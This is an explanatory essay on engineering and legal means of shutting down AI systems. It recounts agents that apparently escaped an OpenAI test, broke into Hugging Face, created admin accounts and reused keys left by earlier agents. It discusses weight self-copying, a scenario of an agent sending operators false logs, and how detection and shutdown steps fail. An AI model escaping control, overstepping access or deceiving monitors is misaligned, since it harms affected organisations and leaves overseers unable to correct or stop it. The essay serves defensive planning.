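| 25 | OpenAI stops training and inference for the main model and for others derived from it |
| 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint, which had been receiving little traffic |

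OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the agents reached the internet and six days after Hugging Face shut them out. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have ended the attack on purpose. METR thinks an outside process killed the agents that stopped on 12 July, because so many stopped together and none had been discussing an approaching limit, but it could not identify the process. The 11 agents that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning.

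Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff revoked the stolen login details and closed the routes in, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attackers' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Some agents didn't detect the lockout. One interpreted the errors as signs of an overloaded service and decided to wait.

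Hugging Face's cut protected its own systems, but agents were still running at OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, some of them broke further into OpenAI's research network. On 19 July, agents built on a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping every instance of the first model would not have prevented this, so after a shutdown, staff also have to remove whatever the system left on other machines. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

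A local cut should have been easy here, because the hardware belonged to one company and no customer depended on the test. A cut at OpenAI on 11 July would probably have stopped the attack within minutes, but OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack. Hugging Face found out about it but couldn't tell whose hardware the agents were running on. After OpenAI learned of the attack, it took nine days to find the last checkpoint on its own machines.

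An operator can prepare for this by keeping a register of every stored copy of the weights and every running instance, and checking it against what is actually on the machines. A shutdown drill should include a search for instances missing from the register.

### Whether a model can copy itself

To keep a copy of itself running elsewhere, a model would have to obtain its own weights, send out a very large file, find machines that could run it, and keep them once their owners noticed or a bill came due. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists copying weights to external servers among the behaviours policymakers should know about. But copying a file in a test is much easier than keeping a copy running for months while people search for it.

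In July, OpenAI's agents showed several of the skills involved. They reached the internet without permission, took over machines at other companies and moved files between them. They took login details, code and data from Hugging Face, but not a model's weights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against treating evidence for one step as evidence for a whole sequence. Here, there is good evidence that current agents can do some of the steps, but the July break-in doesn't show an agent doing all of them.

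The missing steps shouldn't reassure a designer much, because one agent doesn't have to manage every step alone. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July used keys that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI has responded to the break-in partly by tightening control over access to its weights. It is safest to assume that a capable agent could copy any weights it can read, so the weights should be in storage that the agent's accounts can't open, behind a network link that limits outgoing data.

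### Finding copies and slowing their spread

If copies do escape, the response depends on whether people can still regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. For the impossible cases, the only useful step is to reduce beforehand the number of systems that an AI could attack.

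Barnett and colleagues list emergency measures for the cases in between. Investigators would first try to find the hardware, for example through the network addresses the system uses. Tools that recognise AI-written text might help. The copies might be in a few data centres that people could easily locate and shut down, but if they were on many home computers, finding them all could be "effectively impossible".

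A large number of copies is a problem because investigators have to find every one. If they have a 95 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they have only a 36 per cent chance of finding all of 20 copies (0.95²⁰).

Investigators also need to know whose system it is. RAND, a US research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that attributing the attack was a key need because the international response depended on it. Hugging Face also had difficulty identifying whose system was involved, on a smaller scale.

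Meanwhile, other people would try to slow the spread. Cloud companies, banks and websites that hire freelancers could check that each new customer is a real, identifiable person. Security teams could look for and fix weaknesses in advance. Barnett and colleagues also suggest publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with a rogue system, since it might pay or persuade someone to host a copy.

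Slowing the spread makes the search much easier. Suppose each copy makes *g* new copies a day, and investigators then remove a share *r* of all the copies. Each day, the number of copies is multiplied by:

(1 + *g*)(1 − *r*)

The number of copies falls only if investigators remove more each day than the system makes. If every copy makes one new copy a day, they have to remove more than half of all copies every day, including the new ones. If identity checks and repaired software slow copying to one new copy every ten days, removing a little over 9 per cent a day is enough. Real copies would not multiply so steadily, but removing copies and slowing their spread are each unlikely to succeed alone.

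Much of this depends on work done years earlier. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. Concentrating AI chips in registered data centres would take significant effort. Chips that reliably report their own location, and models that run only on particular hardware, don't yet exist even as working prototypes. (Chips that need a regular licence could stop copies on hardware that nobody has located. Versions of this technology exist, according to Axios, but they would need hardening against attempts to get round them.)

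### Pulses, an internet shutdown and hunter programs

When people can't find the copies, they sometimes propose stopping everything at once. Vermeer (2025) examined three such proposals for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. The study assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. It considers only global measures that the United States could take quickly and alone, so it leaves out local ones, such as cutting power to data centres, which Vermeer thinks are probably critical parts of a wider strategy.

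One option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, or 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components.

Buildings weaken the pulse, and metal siding without windows reduces it about tenfold, which would leave 50 volts across the same antenna. Vermeer expects large computing facilities to be among the better-shielded buildings, and many electronic devices also have some protection against static electricity. Nobody could know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

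The strongest part of the pulse also covers a fairly small area. One explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

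The electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions could easily do more damage to everyone else than to the AI. Power grids are especially vulnerable because their long wires pick up more of the pulse. An AI with shielded machines or stored backups might recover before people did. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and strike back. Vermeer concludes that the option is highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances.

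A government could shut down the internet to separate the copies from one another and from their targets. It could interfere with the system that routes traffic between networks, disrupt the domain name system (which turns website names into numerical addresses), or physically disconnect important cables and equipment. Vermeer finds formidable obstacles to all three. The internet has many operators in many countries, and engineers designed it to route around broken links, so a shutdown would probably be incomplete, but it would still severely disrupt essential services.

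As with any network cut, each copy could keep computing, and the people looking for the copies would lose their own means of communication.

The remaining option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. Vermeer considers "digital vermin" and "hunter/killer" programs that would pursue it across the network. They would be much more selective than a nuclear explosion, but nobody knows whether they would work against a sophisticated opponent, and people might lose control of them too. A hunter program that could reach every copy of a rogue AI would itself be a capable system running in many places, so it would need a reliable shutdown method before anyone released it.

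Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. The study also concludes that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, because sudden action by one country is risky and probably insufficient, and that their first priority should be to prevent such a spread. The study is preliminary, and some of its judgements rest on guesses about an AI that doesn't exist. But the physical limits of the pulse and the disruption from losing the internet don't depend on those guesses, so its pessimism about these two options seems justified.

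### How far scarce hardware helps

Someone could reply that this spread is unlikely because the largest models need expensive chips that few people have. Investigators would only have to search places with enough of these chips, and most of those places belong to companies that governments can contact. Barnett and colleagues agree that shutting down an AI confined to data centres is technically fairly simple.

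The reply is strongest for training, because a large training run may need thousands of chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding Llama 3.1's 810 gigabytes of weights takes 11 of them. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two, usually with a small loss of quality, reduces that to six, which fit in a standard eight-chip server. If each chip draws about 1 kilowatt, the 25 kVA transformer on the pole could supply two or three of these servers.

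Such servers are expensive, but many companies own them or rent them out. Hugging Face had no trouble running GLM-5.2, a capable openly published model, on its own machines. It used the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack after commercial providers' safeguards had blocked the work. A search for a hidden copy would therefore have to cover any organisation with a few good servers, and there are many more of these than companies that train the largest models.

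The hardware is also becoming less scarce. Barnett and colleagues cite 2025 forecasts that the world's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. They also warn that better algorithms could let dangerous activities run on less computing power, perhaps little enough to make consumer machines a concern. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon be as capable as its July agents.

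Scarce hardware therefore offers real protection for now, especially against copies of the largest models. The protection for a particular system depends on the smallest machine that can run it at a useful speed. A shutdown specification should name that machine, and someone should retest that minimum whenever engineers find a way to compress the model further.

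## Ordering a manual shutdown and restarting afterwards

A crew repairing a power line can't rely on an open cutout alone, because someone who doesn't know about the work might close it again. OSHA therefore regulates how workers keep a circuit dead. Its rule 1910.269 covers power lines, and 1910.147 covers machine servicing in factories and similar workplaces.

### Locking, tagging and testing a circuit

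Where a control room runs the line, the main steps under 1910.269 are:

1. One member of the crew takes charge and asks the system operator, who controls the switching, to disconnect a section of line.
2. Workers open every switch through which a known source could feed that section. They lock each switch open if its design allows, and attach a tag that forbids anyone to operate it. If automatic or remote controls could close the switch again, they tag those controls too and disable them where possible.
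3. The system operator gives the crew clearance, which is permission to work on the section, and the crew tests the line with a voltage detector.
4. The crew connects the line to earth. If someone energises it by mistake, the current should flow to earth and trip the protection upstream.
5. When the work is finished, the person in charge warns the crew, checks that everyone is clear and the earth connections are off, and gives up the clearance.
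6. Nobody may restore the supply until every crew on the section has given up its clearance and the tags are off.

Some power sources are easy to forget. For example, a badly wired generator in one house can feed power backwards through the transformer, which raises the voltage to that of the line.

The factory rule relies more on personal locks. Only workers the employer has trained and authorised may apply a lock, and normally only the worker who applied it may remove it. If that worker has gone home, the employer may remove the lock, but must first confirm that the worker has left and try to contact them. The employer must also make sure the worker knows the lock was removed before they return to work. A tag gives weaker protection than a lock because it only warns people.

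Most of these steps have a counterpart in an AI shutdown:

| On the line | In an AI shutdown |
|---|---|
| One person takes charge of the clearance | One named person leads the response and records each order |
| Open every source | Stop every instance in the register, at every site |
| Lock and tag the switches | Padlock the rack switches open, and block the model's release in the company's software |
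| Disable automatic reclosing | Turn off the software that starts replacement replicas |
| Test for voltage | Read the meters on the rack cables and the outgoing line |
| Connect the line to earth | Revoke the system's login details, so that a copy nobody has found can do less |
| Every crew gives up its clearance | Everyone investigating agrees before a restart |

The last step is the hardest to copy. On a power line, the people who would be hurt by an early restart control when it happens. Neither the customers waiting for electricity nor a manager who has promised it to them can remove a line worker's tag. In an AI incident, many of the people at risk work elsewhere, as Hugging Face's staff did in July 2026, and have no way to prevent a restart.

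### The Brown report's six rungs

A company can shut down its own servers whenever it likes. If it refuses or has lost control of them, someone else has to act. Colgan and colleagues' Brown University report sets out the possible responses as a ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the bottom:

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
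| 2 | Disconnect the network or revoke login details voluntarily | Developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's hardware |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network companies and the building's operator | One missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
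| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues explain why it would be misleading to treat failures of the first five rungs as independent. A capable system could persuade the developer not to act, feed its operators false monitoring data and take over the computers that would carry out the order. The failures would then share a cause, as they did in the Salem breakers, although here the cause would be deliberate. If each rung had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, all five would fail in only 1 incident in 100,000, but a shared cause would make that more likely.

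The paper's main example is a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. (If a system threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles.) A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's weights, trains the model further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new login details under the firm's billing account and demands payments it calls consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong.

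The developer can't stop this agent, because its licence controls what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no access to the hardware. Revoking login details won't work either, since nobody has a complete list of them. That leaves the data centre's operator, who can cut the power but may not want to disconnect a paying tenant without a court order.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could currently stop an AI system by cutting its electricity both quickly and legally. If the companies didn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts. Congress wrote the federal emergency power over electricity, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, for a different problem. It lets the Energy Department order temporary connections of power plants or transmission lines in a war or an emergency. *The President and the Power Grid* discusses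 the use of this power for a Michigan plant that regulators had already found unnecessary. Using it to disconnect one customer would probably invite a legal challenge.

The finding concerns the speed of a shutdown under US law, so it doesn't mean a shutdown would be impossible. Private contracts could remove some of the delay. A developer could license its weights only to firms that give the developer a working way to stop the model. A colocation contract could let the building's operator disconnect a tenant's racks as soon as a named outside body declares an emergency. The operator in the Brown example could then act without first asking a judge whether it was allowed to.

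### The AI Kill Switch Act

Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. Congress, covers both but leaves most of the engineering to later rules. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

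The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers that system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would review these definitions every year.

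Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop the system's inference
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

Software commands could do all four, and the bill doesn't require any separate hardware. The German broadcaster DW describes the result as disabling or throttling technical processes, not as a physical switch. A company could therefore comply with a script on a management server that the AI system might be able to alter. The bill also doesn't require regular shutdown tests, so a company might first try its shutdown procedure in an emergency. The department could add stricter conditions in its rules, and anyone who wants the switch to be independent of the AI system should ask the department to do so.

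The department could order a company to act after a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism
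- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights

These conditions are broad. The last one might cover an agent that changed a safety setting without permission in order to finish a routine task. But the department can order a shutdown only after determining that an incident *has occurred*, and a credible warning would not be enough. The bill tells the department to consider a graduated scheme, so the rules might require companies to take milder steps after a warning, such as slowing the system or disabling one of its abilities.

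The bill exempts testing, so it may not cover the kind of incident that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside an OpenAI test and used an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that agents on the public internet are no longer in the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of adversarial testing requires. The model's unreleased status would still be an obstacle, because the bill applies only once the company offers the system to others and earns money from it.

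An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before giving it. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the weights and operating records, notify users when practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance by audit, remote data, inspection or other forensic review.

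A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. This suits an emergency because the system stays off while the company contests the order.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the bill's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would be ruinous. A company that earns $7.3 billion a year from its system takes in $20 million a day, and a company that earns more than that might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply. The Attorney General could also go to court, which may be the stronger threat to a very large company.

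Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That is long compared with the July break-in, in which Hugging Face shut out the attackers two days after they entered its production systems. The department could act before receiving a report only if it had learned of the incident some other way.

Marlin, a critic quoted by Computer Weekly, objects that nobody has defined who decides, how fast, or what happens if a false alarm takes down something critical. The bill specifies who decides, but it calls for some steps "as soon as practicable" and sets no time limit for the shutdown itself. Marlin also warns that criminals could steal a shutdown control, fake an order or hold the control for ransom. A company can reduce the danger of fake orders by calling the department back on a number agreed in advance, and it can disconnect the network during the call.

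In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, the bill will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it.

### California's order

California went further on independent checking. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which Gavin Newsom issued on 18 September, gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, covering both technical feasibility and likely effectiveness. The agency had to consider a compulsory kill switch for frontier models, the most capable ones, with an independent organisation regularly verifying that the switch worked. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*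 (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived an idea from a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

Four outside experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) describes their work as combining technology, policy and governance. They were also to consult technical researchers, which is important because a shutdown law needs advice from people who build power systems and run data centres.

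The state published the recommendations on 18 November. Companies would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), independent testing would cover training and development as well as release. That would include unreleased models, which the federal bill mostly leaves out.

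These are recommendations, and the state would need new legislation to make them binding. The independent checkers aren't ready either. California has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria and procedures for organisations that want to do the checking.

### Acting before anyone knows who is responsible

A government with the power to order a shutdown still has to know whose system to stop. In RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which advises the US president in a crisis. Over four runs of the scenario, they had to work out what it meant for national security, discuss responses and recommend one to the president.

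RAND reports that the participants favoured incompatible actions depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. Retaliating against another country would be a terrible mistake if the attack came from an escaped American system, and searching for an escaped system could waste days if a foreign government was directing the attack.

Many participants thought current capabilities were inadequate and that a rogue agent that had spread as far as the one in the scenario might be nearly impossible to counter. Their priorities were faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis. The runs show that attribution could delay a decision even when everyone agrees that the attack is serious, though four runs of one scenario can't establish how real officials would perform.

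An operator doesn't need to settle that question before cutting off its own servers. If a data centre is sending out attacks, disconnecting it is sensible whether the model has acted on its own, a criminal has stolen an account or a foreign government is giving the orders. A fuse link likewise melts whether a squirrel or a lightning strike caused the short circuit. The operator's written procedure should therefore make harmful activity the condition for a shutdown order, and leave it to the investigation afterwards to determine who was responsible.

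### When people can't take over

Some systems are dangerous to disconnect because people depend on them. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent false readings to MCAS, software that could automatically push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

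The pilots had two cutout switches that disconnected the electric motor moving the stabiliser. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew used them, and the software's next command then had no effect.

It also left the pilots with only a hand-turned wheel to move the stabiliser. The stabiliser was at about half the setting it had been at before MCAS intervened, which still pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was flying very fast. In these conditions, air pressing on the tail makes the wheel hard to turn. About a minute after the cutout, the first officer tried the wheel and reported that it wasn't working. About a minute and a half later, the flight recorder showed the electric trim working again, so the crew had apparently turned the switches back on. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

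The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that the false commands were a cause, but thought the crew should also have made better use of the electric trim and controlled the engine thrust to keep the speed down. Even on that view, disconnecting the automation was safe only if the pilots first got the aircraft into a state they could control by hand.

Boeing had also changed what the switches did. On the previous generation of the 737, one switch disconnected the automatic trim and left the pilots' electric trim working. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both kinds of trim. With the older switches, the pilots could have cut off the software and kept the trim motor they needed.

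A hospital that depends on an AI service could face a similar problem. Suppose the service drafts reports on 600 scans a day, and a radiologist needs 4 minutes to check a draft but 12 minutes to read a scan without one. Checking every draft takes 40 hours of work, which five radiologists can do in eight-hour shifts. If someone shuts down the service, the same five can read only 200 scans a day, and the backlog grows by 400 scans each day.

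The safe state for this hospital therefore can't just be "service off". Someone has to decide beforehand which 200 scans come first, which patients can wait and which other hospital will take some of the work. The radiologists should also practise reading scans without the drafts, because they may lose the skill if they don't use it. The hospital should keep the scans on a separate system, so that cutting off the AI doesn't also cut off access to the images, the way the MAX switches also cut off the motor.

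The AI Kill Switch Act mentions moving dependent work to a backup system or to an earlier version of the system being shut down. An earlier version is convenient because it already fits the hospital's software, but it may have the same fault, especially if the two versions share much of their training. A product from another supplier is less likely to share the fault. For critical work, the best backup may be a paper list and enough trained staff.

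At a utility, the state of the equipment when the AI is shut down also matters. If an AI service controls the pumps for a town's water, switching it off is fairly safe when the tanks are half full, because the staff have hours to take over, but much less safe when the service has let the tanks run nearly dry. The utility needs a simple controller that always keeps enough water in the tanks, whatever the AI commands. If the tanks hold 6,000 cubic metres and the town uses 500 an hour, a full supply lasts 12 hours. If the staff need 3 hours to reach the pumps and take control, the controller should never let the tanks fall below 1,500 cubic metres, and preferably should keep a good deal more.

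Before an operator connects an AI service to critical work, it should ask each customer what would happen in the first hour, day and week without the service. If a customer has no answer, the operator should deal with that before the service goes live, because it may otherwise hesitate to order a shutdown in an emergency.

### Conditions for turning it back on

Another 737 MAX flight shows why a successful shutdown isn't enough. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flying from Denpasar to Jakarta had the same kind of trouble with MCAS, used the cutout switches, and landed safely. According to Indonesian investigators, there was no entry in the aircraft's log about the switches or the stall warning that had continued through the flight. Engineers worked on the logged symptoms and returned the aircraft to service. It crashed the next morning, killing all 189 people on board.

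An AI company could easily make the same mistake. If someone stops a misbehaving model and a brief report leaves out the worst part, the next shift may restart the model because customers are complaining. Four conditions would make this less likely.

**The investigators have found the cause.** They should be able to explain what the system did, why it did it and why existing safeguards didn't prevent it. If possible, they should reproduce the behaviour in an isolated copy. A statement such as "the agent behaved unexpectedly" doesn't explain the cause. A false trip needs an explanation too, but if the fault was in a detector, the company can restart the AI system much sooner. Staff will be more willing to press the button if they know that a mistaken shutdown won't last for days.

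**Someone has preserved the evidence.** The evidence includes the weights, the logs, any copy of working memory, and a record of who gave each order. The team that runs the service shouldn't have the only copy, and the AI system should have no access to any of it. Investigators should work on duplicates, because rerunning or retraining the original could destroy the behaviour they are trying to understand.

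**The fault is gone from every place it reached.** A company can't replace a bad tendency in a model's weights the way a crew replaces a fuse link. It may have to retrain the model or go back to a version from before the problem appeared, and then test it in the situation that caused the shutdown. It also has to remove any accounts, stored keys or running programs that the system left behind. If the investigators never find the cause, the earlier version is usually the better choice, but with fewer permissions than it had before.

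**Someone other than the operator approves the restart.** The operator loses money every hour the service is off, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether the danger has passed. Factories have a simple device for this, a steel hasp that holds a switch open and takes several padlocks. An AI company could give one lock to the lead investigator, one to the head of security and one to an outside body representing the people the system might harm. The switch would stay open until all three had removed their locks. (The *Guillotine* design applies a similar principle by requiring more administrators to relax a restriction than to impose one.)

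A holder could disappear or refuse without giving a reason, so the company needs a written procedure for replacing holders. OSHA's rule on an absent worker's lock is a reasonable starting point. The company should try to reach the holder, record why it couldn't, and have the outside body appoint a replacement. If the outside body itself refuses, a regulator or court should decide, and the system should stay off in the meantime.

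The AI Kill Switch Act sets no such conditions. It requires a company to preserve the weights, but it doesn't specify how long an order lasts, what the company must fix, or who may permit a restart. A revised bill could keep each order in force until the department receives the findings of an independent investigation and agrees in writing to lift the order.

Even after approval, the company should restart in stages. It could first run the model without a network connection, then give it 1 per cent of its normal work. Suppose the service handles 10 million requests a day and the fault appears, on average, once in every 100,000. At 1 per cent, the fault would appear about once a day, so a three-day trial would have a 95 per cent chance of showing it at least once. A rarer fault would need a longer trial. A fault that appears only when the model has wide permissions might not show up in these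 stages, so the company should restore those permissions last and one at a time.
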